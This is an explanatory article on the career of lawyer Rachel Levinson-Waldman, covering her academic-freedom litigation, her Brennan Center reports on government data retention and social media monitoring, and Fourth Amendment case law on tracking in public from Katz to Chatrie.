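# Rachel Levinson-Waldman: legal career and work on government surveillance

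## Education, early career and posts at the Brennan Center

Rachel Levinson-Waldman is an American lawyer who works on government surveillance. She directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Her profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, lists subjects including police access to social media, license plate readers, body cameras and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. She also writes about the information federal agencies collect on immigrants and travellers.

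Before working on surveillance, Levinson-Waldman litigated housing discrimination cases at the US Department of Justice from 2003 to 2006. From 2006 to 2011 she was a lawyer for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), where she worked mainly on academic freedom.

The First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution come up throughout her work. The First protects speech, the press, religion, assembly and, through court rulings, association from government interference. The Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government.

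### Education and the Justice Department

Levinson-Waldman earned a BA in religion, cum laude, from Williams College and graduated from the University of Chicago Law School in 2002, according to her HuffPost contributor biography. Her profile on The Org, a site that publishes companies' organisation charts, also lists a year abroad at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. After law school she clerked for Judge M. Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Clerks research the law for judges and help draft their opinions.

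Levinson-Waldman was a trial attorney in the Housing and Civil Enforcement Section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division from 2003 to 2006, according to her author page at Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The department's *Recent Accomplishments of the Housing and Civil Enforcement Section* (2005) lists the laws the Section enforces: the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers hotels, restaurants and other public accommodations, and the land-use provisions of a 2000 statute that protects religious institutions.

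Levinson-Waldman worked on the Fair Housing Act, which bars discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or family status. Most disputes under the act begin with one person and one landlord. The Justice Department gets involved in two main ways. It takes some individual complaints to court after the federal housing department has investigated them, and it can sue on its own authority when it believes that a landlord, developer or lender has engaged in a "pattern or practice" of discrimination.

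A pattern of discrimination is hard to prove because a landlord who tells a Black applicant that a flat is taken seldom writes down the reason. The Department of Justice therefore sends two testers with similar incomes and histories, who differ in a trait such as race, to ask about the same flat. Its lawyers then compare what the landlord told each of them. In the 2008 fiscal year, after Levinson-Waldman had left, the Department ran a record number of these tests and filed three pattern-or-practice cases based on them, according to a later edition of its *Recent Accomplishments*.

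Many cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Between the start of the George W. Bush administration and July 2005, the Section filed 171 new lawsuits and obtained 164 consent decrees. In a 2025 New York case that the local US Attorney's Office brought, for example, the Department of Justice reported that one apartment building owner had to rebuild the parts that disabled people could not use, pay a $10,000 civil penalty and pay $20,000 to the people harmed. Levinson-Waldman's biographies mention the statute but name no cases, so it is unclear which ones she handled.

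### Counsel to the professors' association

Professors founded the AAUP in 1915 to defend academic freedom, and by 2010 it had more than 48,000 members. For roughly its first four decades it stayed out of court. It wrote policy statements, investigated colleges that seemed to have violated them and publicly censured the offenders. It began taking part in court cases in the late 1950s, according to the AAUP's history of its litigation. Since then it has usually filed amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. The AAUP says its president, general counsel and general secretary decide whether to file a brief, with advice from a committee of legal experts, and that it rarely becomes a party itself.

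Levinson-Waldman joined as associate counsel in 2006 and was senior counsel by July 2007. She appears as Rachel Levinson in documents from these years. She ran the in-house legal docket, contributed to amicus briefs and policy work, gave talks, and commented often in the higher education press, according to HuffPost.

For one of those talks, at the association's summer school, she prepared a long outline, *Academic Freedom and the First Amendment* (2007). Her main point is that people confuse academic freedom with First Amendment rights, though the two overlap only in part. The First Amendment binds the government, so it protects professors at state universities but not at private ones, and it covers speech on all sorts of topics. Academic freedom covers only teaching, learning and research, but it can protect staff at private institutions too, because it has sources besides the Constitution.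 A faculty handbook may promise it, and some courts treat handbooks as binding contracts. Courts also look to custom, particularly the AAUP's 1940 joint statement of principles.

The constitutional concept of academic freedom grew out of the loyalty oaths of the McCarthy era. In 1952, the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that barred members of "subversive" groups from public teaching jobs. Justice William O. Douglas's dissent was the first Supreme Court opinion to mention academic freedom. In 1967, the Court reversed itself in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* and called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment".

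Levinson told the professors that the law is still unsettled on how far that concern extends in the classroom. Much depends on whether a remark is germane to the course. In 2001 a federal appeals court protected an adjunct instructor who had discussed racial and sexual slurs in a lecture on how language marginalises people. The same year it upheld the suspension of an English professor whose vulgarities, in the court's view, had nothing to do with the subject. Another appeals court sided with a college that had dropped an instructor over a word-association exercise, because no earlier ruling had clearly established a right to run it.

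### The Virginia demand for a climate scientist's records

Her best-documented AAUP dispute began in April 2010. Kenneth Cuccinelli, then attorney general of Virginia and a public opponent of the theory of global warming, served the University of Virginia with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that an investigator can issue before filing a lawsuit. He wanted records on Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had left the university in 2005. The demand covered Mann's correspondence with any of 39 other scientists and all materials, including computer programs, from five research grants. According to the AAUP's *Cuccinelli v. Rector & Visitors of the University of Virginia*, someone had leaked emails from a British university in late 2009. One mentioned a "trick", meaning a statistical method, behind Mann's well-known graph of rising temperatures. Penn State, where Mann had moved,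 and an independent British panel investigated and found no research misconduct.

Cuccinelli relied on the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, on the theory that Mann might have defrauded the state when applying for research money. The act requires the attorney general to have "reason to believe" that someone has committed fraud.

University officials at first said they were inclined to comply. The AAUP and the Virginia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to the university's board and urged it to fight. Levinson-Waldman, speaking for the AAUP in a statement that the ACLU published, called the demand "a shot across the bow to all public universities in Virginia" and said its breadth suggested an intention to intimidate. Kent Willis, who ran the ACLU branch, said a judge should decide which documents the university had to hand over, even if Cuccinelli's worry about fraud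 was sincere.

The university went to court, and four organisations supported it with an amicus brief before a hearing that the ACLU of Virginia (2010) listed for August 20. Levinson-Waldman was one of three lawyers on the brief. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia*, Glenberg, Levinson and Wheeler (2010) argued that the First Amendment requires the state to give a stronger justification than usual when it demands scholars' papers, and that Cuccinelli had given almost none. They did not claim that research is immune from investigation.

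They began with *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), in which the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of a man who had refused to answer a state attorney general's questions about his university lectures. In both cases a state attorney general was examining the content of academic work, but New Hampshire was looking for subversives, while Virginia had at least a nominal interest in how scientists had spent its money.

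Scientists share hunches and half-formed doubts in emails to colleagues, and the lawyers next argued that they would write fewer if they expected an attorney general to read them. Professors would avoid contentious subjects, and universities worried about legal bills would avoid hiring those who did not. The lawyers cited a 2008 study by Joanna Kempner of researchers with federal health grants whose work had been criticized in congressional hearings. More than half of them censored themselves afterwards; some dropped topics, and a few changed jobs. The study is decent evidence of the effect on scientists who become targets, but weaker evidence of the effect on those who do not, which was the larger part of the argument.

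Under other Supreme Court cases, a state that investigates in an area the First Amendment protects must show a "substantial relation" between the information it wants and a compelling public interest. The lawyers argued that Cuccinelli suspected Mann only because others had attacked his findings. They said such scientific criticism is an ordinary part of peer review. Cuccinelli responded that the attorney general, not scientific panels, decides what counts as fraud in law. Glenberg and colleagues conceded that the standards differ, but replied that the fraud statute requires knowledge or intent, which seemed very unlikely after several expert bodies had found no impropriety.

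A 2000 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Virginia was awkward for the lawyers. It said that if the Constitution contains any right of academic freedom, the right belongs to the university and not to the individual professor. The lawyers argued in a footnote that the distinction makes no difference when an outside official threatens the whole institution. That was enough here, because the university itself had brought the challenge. If the university had handed over the files, as it first seemed ready to do, Mann might have had little constitutional basis for objecting, which partly explains why the AAUP put so much effort into the letter in the spring.

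In late August the county court set the demand aside. According to the ACLU of Virginia, it ruled that Cuccinelli had not specified what the alleged fraud was, and that the demand could not cover four of the five grants because the money was federal. The ruling allowed a narrower demand, and Cuccinelli served one in October and also appealed. The same four organisations filed a second brief in the Virginia Supreme Court in April 2011. Two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale wrote it, and Levinson-Waldman's visible contribution was a public statement calling the investigation a "fishing expedition".

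The university won in 2012, after she had left the AAUP. The Virginia Supreme Court held that the fraud statute lets the attorney general send demands to any "person", and that a state university, as a state agency, is not one. The records therefore stayed private, and the court treated all other questions as moot, including whether the First Amendment would have protected them.

The reasoning also did not protect the same papers from requests under Virginia's Freedom of Information Act, which do not require any suspicion of fraud. When the university received such a request for a professor's records, the AAUP and others sent a letter with twelve signatories asking officials to use the act's exemption for unpublished research, the Augusta Free Press reported. This put the groups in an uncomfortable position, since they generally favour open government, and they asked only for narrow exceptions.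 Levinson-Waldman discussed the problem in a September 2011 issue brief on information requests and academic freedom, which the American Constitution Society's *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* lists under her present surname. The Virginia Supreme Court later rejected a request for Mann's records under the Freedom of Information Act too.

### The Brennan Center

In a job notice reproduced by electionline (*Senior Counsel, Voting Rights Program*), the Brennan Center describes itself as a nonpartisan law and policy institute. Its lawyers, researchers and advocates publish research, draft policy and litigate. The Brennan Center for Justice (2020) groups their work under headings such as voting and elections, money in politics, the courts, criminal justice and government power. The Liberty and National Security Program covers surveillance, counterterrorism and executive power. The program's stated aim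 is national security policy that is effective and respects the Constitution.

Levinson-Waldman probably joined the Brennan Center in January 2012. The only source for this date is her profile on The Org, which is unreliable on other points. It lists her as managing director from her first day and places a 2024 fellowship before she joined the Center. Still, the date fits well with the end of her AAUP job in 2011, and no other biography contradicts it.

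Her titles since then have to be pieced together because many websites still carry old ones. Truthout's undated *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* lists her as counsel, presumably her first post. She was senior counsel by the time of a Government Executive biography that mentions her 2013 report on what the government does with Americans' data, and she still had that title on an ACLU page with an article from April 2018. Brookings' *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* lists her next title, deputy director, but is undated, so the promotion can only be placed after the spring of 2018.

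The Brennan Center for Justice's page *Rachel Levinson-Waldman* lists her as managing director. It mentions her 2024 fellowship at New Zealand's privacy regulator, so she held the post that year or later. Her newest title is director, which appears in a Knight First Amendment Institute biography that otherwise follows the Center's almost word for word. Her Just Security page lists her as managing director.

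Levinson-Waldman is a director of the program, and Elizabeth Goitein and Faiza Patel are senior directors, according to the Brennan Center for Justice and Just Security's *Faiza Patel* respectively. Goitein was previously co-director, according to the National Task Force on Election Crises' *Elizabeth Goitein*. By title, Levinson-Waldman ranks just below the two of them, though their biographies do not include reporting lines. Both Goitein and Levinson-Waldman work on surveillance. Goitein, a former Senate lawyer, is best known for her work on presidential emergency powers and government secrecy, while Levinson-Waldman concentrates on the technology that police and immigration agencies use.

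## Government data collection and tracking in public places

In October 2013, four months after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began leaking documents about the National Security Agency (NSA), the Brennan Center published a long report by Levinson-Waldman on personal data held by the federal government. Her colleagues had already written about whether the government should collect so much. *What the Government Does with Americans' Data* (Levinson-Waldman, 2013) examined what happens to the "misses", the information agencies collect about Americans that shows no sign of crime or terrorism.

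In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had spied on civil rights leaders, student groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress and the Justice Department responded with rules that generally required some factual reason for suspicion before an agency could collect personal information for policing or domestic security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress and successive attorneys general relaxed those rules, in some cases removing the need for any suspicion.

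After the September 11 attacks, many officials concluded that agencies had failed to "connect the dots". Levinson-Waldman agreed that agencies had failed to share important information. But the information the 9/11 Commission described mostly concerned known terrorists and crimes such as visa fraud, and she did not think it justified storing details about ordinary residents.

### What agencies kept, and for how long

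Levinson-Waldman examined five kinds of data. She chose kinds for which the looser rules made agencies likely to collect innocent people's information, and for which enough of the retention policy was public to study. She therefore left out databases whose rules were entirely secret. The retention periods below are those she found in 2013.

| Kind of data | How agencies got it | How long they kept it |
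|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | Police, guards and members of the public reported behaviour that might relate to terrorism | 180 days to five years in one FBI system, five years in a second, then 30 more in a third |
| FBI assessments | Agents looked into people or groups with no factual basis for suspicion | 20 to 30 years |
| National security letters | The FBI demanded bank, credit, phone and email records without going to a judge | Apparently 30 years after the investigation closed |
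| Border searches of devices | Officers searched travellers' phones and laptops without suspicion | 5 to 20 years for seized information; up to 75 years for the record of the search |
| NSA communications data | The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and their messages when it targeted foreigners | Five years for phone records; up to six for messages, or longer if they held intelligence or evidence of a crime |

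Suspicious activity reports could remain in FBI files for decades. For example, if a guard reports someone for photographing a bridge, local police send the report to a fusion center, where state, local and federal officers pool information. If an analyst there decides the behaviour might relate to terrorism, other agencies can see the report. Even when the FBI then found no connection to terrorism, it deleted the report only from its unclassified system after 180 days, and kept a copy in a classified system for five years and in its case files for another 30. The number of these terrorism-related reports rose from about 3,000 in January 2010 to nearly 28,000 in October 2012, and the FBI did not track how many had been useful.

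FBI assessments also produced a lot of material. Agents could watch a person's home, send in informants, search commercial databases and read public Facebook posts, a practice Levinson-Waldman later wrote about at length. In one 24-month period the FBI opened nearly 43,000 terrorism-related assessments, and fewer than 2,000 led to an investigation based on suspicion. A quick check is meant to rule people out, so the low rate is not damning in itself, but Levinson-Waldman objected that the FBI then kept the files from the other 41,000 or so.

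Officers at the border searched the devices of nearly 5,000 people in the 2010 fiscal year, a small fraction of all travellers. They could hold a device for five days, or copy it and take 30 days to look through the copy. Supervisors could extend both periods. If officers found nothing relevant, they generally had to destroy the copy, but they could keep their notes on what the traveller had been reading.

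Sharing between agencies weakened the time limits further, because copies of a record could survive after one agency deleted it. The National Counterterrorism Center, which the government set up in 2004 to analyse terrorism intelligence, could copy whole databases from other agencies, including ones unrelated to terrorism. Under its 2008 rules, it had to remove non-terrorism information about Americans, generally within 180 days. New rules in 2012 let it keep and search that information for up to five years.

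### The argument over keeping it

Levinson-Waldman worried most about misuse. A Commerce Department agent, for example, was indicted for using a federal database to follow a former girlfriend. The agent had looked her up more than 150 times in a year, and pleaded guilty in 2009. In Maryland, a state police officer spent at least 288 hours undercover among peaceful activists. The police labelled at least 53 of them terrorists in their own database and passed the labels to federal databases.

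She also argued that useless data makes useful data harder to find. Before a man tried to blow up a plane to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, intelligence agencies held important information about the plot. A White House review found that this information was "embedded in a large volume of other data".

The agencies' best argument for keeping data is that nobody can tell in advance which data will matter. Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said in March 2013 that the value of a piece of information becomes clear only when it can be connected with something that arrives later, so the agency tries to keep everything. In its manual for investigators, the FBI gave much the same reason for keeping material from assessments.

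Levinson-Waldman rejected a version of this argument that relies on data mining, in which software looks for patterns that predict an attack. Banks can find stolen credit cards this way because fraud is common and repetitive, and a false alarm takes only a phone call to resolve. Terrorist attacks are rare and unlike one another, and a false alarm can put someone on a watchlist. She cited an estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier of a billion false alarms for every real plot. If a system checks a trillion calls, purchases and other events a year, wrongly flags one in a hundred, and there are ten real plots, it produces ten billion false alarms, or a billion per plot. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate, but even one error in a million would produce 100,000 false alarms per plot.

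This does not fully answer Hunt, though, because an agency can also keep old records to look up a suspect once it has a name, which requires no prediction. Levinson-Waldman distinguished such searches from pattern mining and compared them to traditional detective work. Her case against storing innocent people's data for these searches therefore rests on the risk of misuse and on what she called the "scant public evidence of benefits". Much of the evidence on benefits is classified, so its absence from public view proves little. But agencies that want to keep data for decades should at least measure whether keeping it helps, and the FBI was not measuring this for suspicious activity reports.

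She made five recommendations:

- Agencies should publish their policies for every database, or a summary where full disclosure would endanger national security.
- They should not keep or share domestically gathered information about Americans for law enforcement or intelligence without reasonable suspicion of a crime, except briefly for help such as translation.
- Congress should strengthen the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits federal records on individuals but has broad exceptions, and create an independent board to oversee it.
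- The National Counterterrorism Center should report on how it uses its wider powers, and an independent study should test whether it needs five years.
- Inspectors general or outside bodies should regularly audit what agencies collect, keep and share.

The suspicion requirement would have changed the most. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard that requires only specific facts amounting to more than a hunch. Still, nobody could meet it for a database of nearly everyone's phone calls. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015.

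### Privacy in public

The 2013 proposals depended on Congress and the agencies. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a law review article, Levinson-Waldman (2017) focused instead on the courts and on the initial collection of information. She asked when watching people in public becomes a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment limits police surveillance only if it counts as a search, in which case officers usually need a warrant. A warrant requires probable cause and a specific description of what officers will search.

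For a long time, the Fourth Amendment almost never limited government tracking in public places. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the FBI needed a warrant to listen in on a call from a public phone booth. The modern test comes from that case, and under it the police conduct a search when they intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". But in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that officers did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. It added that "dragnet-type" surveillance might be different.

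People on the road in 1983 had some privacy in practice because following them was expensive. Levinson-Waldman called this "structural privacy." Police who could afford to tail only a few suspects had to choose them carefully. Cheap cameras, phones and trackers have removed that limit without any change in the law.

The Supreme Court began to respond in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device, reasoning that doesn't cover tracking by camera or phone. But an overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking itself invaded privacy, a view expressed in two opinions. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people had never expected the police to record a car's every movement for weeks, because doing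 so was too difficult and costly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that even short-term tracking can reveal someone's politics, religion and sex life. Levinson-Waldman quoted this concern in her 2013 report.

Her article turns considerations like these, which courts had raised case by case, into a list. Four factors always apply:

1. "the duration of the surveillance", whether an hour or a month;
2. "the lowering of structural barriers to pervasive surveillance", which shows in how cheap it has become to follow someone;
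3. "the recording of an individual's or group's movements", as opposed to an officer simply watching;
4. "the elicitation of information from within a protected space such as a home".

Two more apply "as appropriate":

5. "whether the technology undermines core constitutional rights", such as free speech and association;
6. "whether surveillance technologies are piggy-backed on each other", as when police add face recognition to a video camera.

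Levinson-Waldman wanted the list of factors to make judges' reasoning more "rigorous" and "replicable". When the factors indicate that surveillance is a search, she thought police could usually get a suitably narrow warrant. If a technology is too sweeping for such a warrant, its use may be unconstitutional. She also warned courts against overusing the "special needs" exception, which allows some searches without a warrant for purposes beyond ordinary policing.

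License plate readers, one of seven technologies the article surveys, illustrate how the factors apply. These cameras, on poles or patrol cars, record the number, time and place of every plate that passes. If police look up a month of records on one driver, the duration is slightly longer than in *Jones*. The search also takes little effort: it is done in seconds, while following the driver around the clock for 30 days would take one officer 720 hours. Because the system records every passing plate, police can look back to a time before they suspected anyone. The fourth factor points the other way, because the cameras see roads and not the insides of houses. The last two depend on the facts: a reader outside a mosque or a union hall raises the fifth, and combining plate records with phone data raises the sixth.

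On balance the list favours requiring a warrant, but none of its factors directly measures the number of cameras. In a town with five cameras, a month of records might show little more than a commute, while hundreds could reveal most of a driver's life. It is also unclear whether the search happens when the cameras record a car or when officials look up its plate. A warrant for a lookup can easily name one plate and one month, but no warrant could describe in advance every car the cameras record.

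### The trouble with drawing lines

Orin Kerr, now a professor at Stanford Law School, had made the main objection to this kind of approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). The "mosaic theory", which Kerr saw in the *Jones* opinions, holds that many small acts of surveillance can together amount to a search even if none would alone. Courts had traditionally judged each step of an investigation separately. Under the mosaic theory, surveillance can begin lawfully and become an illegal search at no clearly defined point. Courts would have to decide whether that happens on day 5 or day 25, and whether ten days of GPS tracking and ten days of camera footage count as twenty. Kerr thought the concern behind the theory was legitimate, but that courts should drop the theory because they could not answer such questions well while technology kept changing.

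Levinson-Waldman's list also has this problem. It does not weight the factors or set a threshold, so two judges could agree on all six and still reach different results. It is more useful for getting judges to explain their decisions than for helping officers decide what to do.

However, Fourth Amendment law already contains vague standards. Police work with probable cause every day, though no court has fixed a percentage for it. Alito also pointed out in *Jones* that officers who are unsure can get a warrant, but that requires probable cause, which they often lack early in a case. The best reply to Kerr is that judging each step separately can produce a clear rule with a bad result. If one sighting of a car on a public road is never a search, and neither is any number of sightings combined, police can compile a month-long record of anyone's travels without asking a judge. This is a strong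 argument for some limit on aggregated data, though not necessarily for six unweighted factors. A legislature could set a fixed number of days, which would be somewhat arbitrary but much easier to follow.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court moved closer to Levinson-Waldman's position in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating several robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of such records is a search. Its reasoning overlaps with her first four factors: the records gave a detailed log of a week's movements, police could get them easily, they showed where someone had been in the past, and people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The Court did not decide whether getting less than seven days of records would also be a search. Levinson-Waldman wrote a Brennan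 Center paper on cell phones, law enforcement and privacy the same year.

The question of shorter periods arose again in a case about a Virginia bank robbery. Police had no suspect, but video showed the robber apparently talking on a phone. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Officers then sought longer, two-hour records for nine of them and the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Three days before the justices heard the case, Kerr (2026) wrote in *The Difficulty of the Search Question* that the Court had long struggled to explain what counts as a search.

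In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that police conduct a search whenever they obtain a phone's location history, however short the period. She reasoned that even a single trip, such as one to a psychiatrist or a political rally, can be private. Officers had also chosen their two hours from a complete location record, so the short period was more a convenience for them than a limit on their power.

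*Chatrie* does not cite Levinson-Waldman's article, and it departs from her approach on duration, the first factor in her list. Kagan asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then again from 12:30. Kerr had used similar questions to argue against adding up surveillance at all, but Kagan used them to protect every hour. Kagan's other reasons are closer to the article: location records are cheap to search, cover the past and can place a person inside a home. For phone location data, however, the Court has replaced the weighing of factors with a fixed rule, which is probably more protective than Levinson-Waldman's six factors would be.

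Alito dissented, but gave some support to the article's premise. He wrote that the Supreme Court considers qualities such as cost, precision, intrusiveness and comprehensiveness when it judges a new technology, and that these vary between technologies. He also argued that the majority had only moved the problem of where to draw the line. Bank records can reveal as much as location data, yet police still do not need a warrant for them.

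Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but would abandon the expectation-of-privacy test and treat location records as the user's property. *Escaping Fourth Amendment Doctrine After Jones*, an essay in a Cato Institute law journal, had called the test "confusing, unworkable" in 2012. Rejecting the test is a more basic challenge to Levinson-Waldman than Kerr's, because her factors are a way of applying it and would be little help in deciding who owns a plate reader's photographs.

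Lawyers disagree about how far *Chatrie* goes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "primarily a modest and incremental expansion" of *Carpenter*. Orin Kerr found the decision surprising and said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough. The government could have difficulty showing that it was, since the warrant let officers choose which users to examine more closely and gave them very little guidance on how to choose.

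The law on plate readers remains unsettled. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, and plate readers also record only what happens there. A defendant with a month of records would therefore have to rely on *Jones* and *Carpenter*, where the length of the tracking still matters. Situations like this are why *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) argues that the Court was wrong to dismiss duration. An officer can clearly photograph a house from the pavement, but might not be allowed to record it for months with a hidden camera on a utility pole.

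## Government monitoring of social media

Social media monitoring is a harder case for Levinson-Waldman than tracking cars on the road, because an officer needs only a web browser, rather than a network of cameras, to follow someone for a month, and people usually publish their posts on purpose. In *Government Access to and Manipulation of Social Media*, a 2018 Howard Law Journal article, Levinson-Waldman conceded that it is "something of an uphill battle" to claim privacy in what people share online.

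### How police watch

In *Private Eyes, They're Watching You*, Levinson-Waldman (2019) reported that of 539 police departments that answered a 2016 survey, 70 percent gathered intelligence from social media and 72 percent used it to monitor "public sentiment". The essay, published in the Oklahoma Law Review, grew out of a lecture she gave in 2018.

Reading public accounts is the simplest method, and it can produce good evidence. In a 2014 New York gang case, investigators went through more than a million social media pages. Prosecutors indicted over a hundred people, and the indictments cited hundreds of posts and messages, including some in which gang members bragged about murders.

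Social media activity can also be misleading. Police arrested Jelani Henry, a New York teenager, after a mistaken identification in an attempted murder case. Prosecutors cited Henry's "likes" on posts about his brother's crew, a loose group of neighbourhood friends, to persuade the judge to deny him bail. Henry spent two years in the Rikers Island jail, about nine months of it in solitary confinement, before the case was dismissed. Levinson-Waldman pointed out that a "like" can mean approval or merely that someone has seen the post.

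When privacy settings hide an account, police can create a fake profile and send a friend request. About two-thirds of the departments surveyed did this. In Memphis, officers created a Facebook user called Bob Smith and used the account to befriend local activists, including supporters of Black Lives Matter. Once someone accepted the request, police could see their posts and the friends who commented on them. Officers then compiled dossiers that listed block parties and school supply drives as well as protests.

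A consent decree from the late 1970s barred the Memphis police from this sort of surveillance of people who were not suspected of crimes. The city argued that the decree predated the internet and covered only in-person meetings. A judge ruled that the city had violated the decree, ordered new policies and training, and appointed a monitor to oversee them. Levinson-Waldman joined the monitoring team as an expert on social media.

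The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) impersonated Sondra Arquiett, a woman it had arrested on drug charges. It took pictures of her and her children from her phone, and an agent used them to run a Facebook profile in her name and contact fugitives. Arquiett sued, arguing that this made her look like an informant and put her in danger. The agency paid $134,000 to settle.

Police also bought software that could search far more posts than an officer could read. From 2014 to 2016, Boston police paid the company Geofeedia to track hashtags about Black Lives Matter, the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and later Muslim Lives Matter, and collected nearly 2,000 posts. In Oregon, an investigator at the state justice department searched for people using the Black Lives Matter hashtag and flagged the department's own civil rights director as a threat to public safety.

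In 2016 the ACLU of Northern California published emails in which Geofeedia advertised its ability to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then barred developers from using their data for surveillance, and several monitoring companies closed or looked for other customers. Levinson-Waldman doubted that such a lucrative business would disappear. One company, Babel Street, was already selling its analysis of posts instead of the posts themselves.

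### The legal limits

The Fourth Amendment offers little protection against an officer who reads public posts. Private posts are not much safer because, under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they reveal to someone else. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had confided in an associate who turned out to be a government informant. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect such misplaced trust. In 2012 a federal court in New York applied the same reasoning to posts shared with Facebook friends.

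Levinson-Waldman replies that deception works differently online. Hoffa could see the man in his hotel suite, so nobody could have persuaded him that the man was his brother. On Facebook, an agent with the right photographs can impersonate a target's brother. This is a good argument about the Arquiett case but a weaker one about the Memphis activists, who accepted a friend request from a stranger.

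She also drew on *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on a week of phone location records, to argue that cheap, large-scale monitoring might need a warrant. But the Court stressed that people cannot avoid creating location records unless they disconnect their phones. Posting is a choice, so the analogy is weaker for posts than for information that software infers and users never posted, such as where they were or who their political associates are.

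She thought the First and Fourteenth Amendments were more promising when police choose their targets by race, religion or politics. The main obstacle was *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which people sued over an Army programme that gathered information on protests. The Supreme Court held that they had to show a specific harm and could not sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking.

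In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over police surveillance of Muslims to proceed. New York police had mapped and infiltrated Muslim communities after the September 11 attacks. The plaintiffs said that the police had singled them out for their religion, and that as a result they went to mosque less often or lost members and customers. The court said that if the police had targeted people because they were Muslim, a sincere concern for public safety would not make the targeting any less intentional.

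The ruling in *Hassan* seems to apply to a search for a Muslim hashtag, although it decided only that the case could continue. Proof is a bigger problem, because most people never find out that an officer has read their posts. The plaintiffs in *Hassan*, however, learned about the programme from the Associated Press, and police documents named them.

Levinson-Waldman proposed rules that police departments could adopt without waiting for the courts. Departments would publish their social media policies, which only 18 of 157 jurisdictions in a Brennan Center survey had done, and ban targeting based on protected speech or traits such as race. Officers could use false identities only in investigations that had a factual basis and where less intrusive methods would not work, and they could never connect with minors online.

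Levinson-Waldman acknowledged that written rules need enforcement. New York's police department had rules for investigating political activity, but in 2016 its inspector general found that half the cases it sampled included no justification for continuing the investigation. She suggested that officers get a prosecutor's opinion before going undercover, which would at least involve someone outside the department.

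### The Homeland Security study

The federal government's programmes were larger and harder to see. In *Social Media Monitoring* (2019), Faiza Patel, Levinson-Waldman, Sophia DenUyl and Raya Koreh tried to map those of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They pieced the study together from press reports, contracts, handbooks, privacy notices and records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. They updated the study in March 2020.

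They covered four agencies within DHS:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checked travellers' accounts, searched phones at the border and used what it found in risk assessments.
- The Transportation Security Administration used CBP's data to screen airline passengers before they flew.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used social media in investigations and to find people who had overstayed their visas.
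- US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) checked refugees and people applying for immigration benefits, such as a new visa status or citizenship.

These programmes were growing quickly. CBP searched the devices of 8,503 travellers in the 2015 fiscal year and 30,200 in 2017. In 2019 the State Department won approval to collect social media usernames from all visa applicants, about 15 million people a year. When CBP reviewed someone who wanted to visit without a visa, it could also examine the friends and followers who had interacted with them, including Americans.

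The study also found the retention problem that Levinson-Waldman had described in 2013. DHS was supposed to keep applications to visit without a visa for no more than three years, but CBP could keep a copy in its main screening database for 15 years.

The best evidence on whether this monitoring worked came from the government. In 2016, DHS ran six pilot programmes, five at USCIS and one at ICE. USCIS screened 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 people seeking immigration benefits. According to a brief DHS prepared for the incoming Trump administration, social media helped in only "a small number of cases", mainly by suggesting further questions. Staff often could not tell whether an account belonged to the applicant or whether its contents were genuine. DHS also warned that mass screening took officers away from the targeted checks they were trained to do.

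The low number of hits does not by itself show that the checks failed, since very few of the applicants may have been dangerous. Stronger evidence against the checks is that in three of the four refugee pilots, social media showed no clear link to a security concern even for applicants whom other checks had flagged. However, the DHS inspector general found in 2017 that the department had not properly measured the pilots' effectiveness. The pilots are therefore a poor basis for expanding the programmes, but they do not prove that social media checks can never help.

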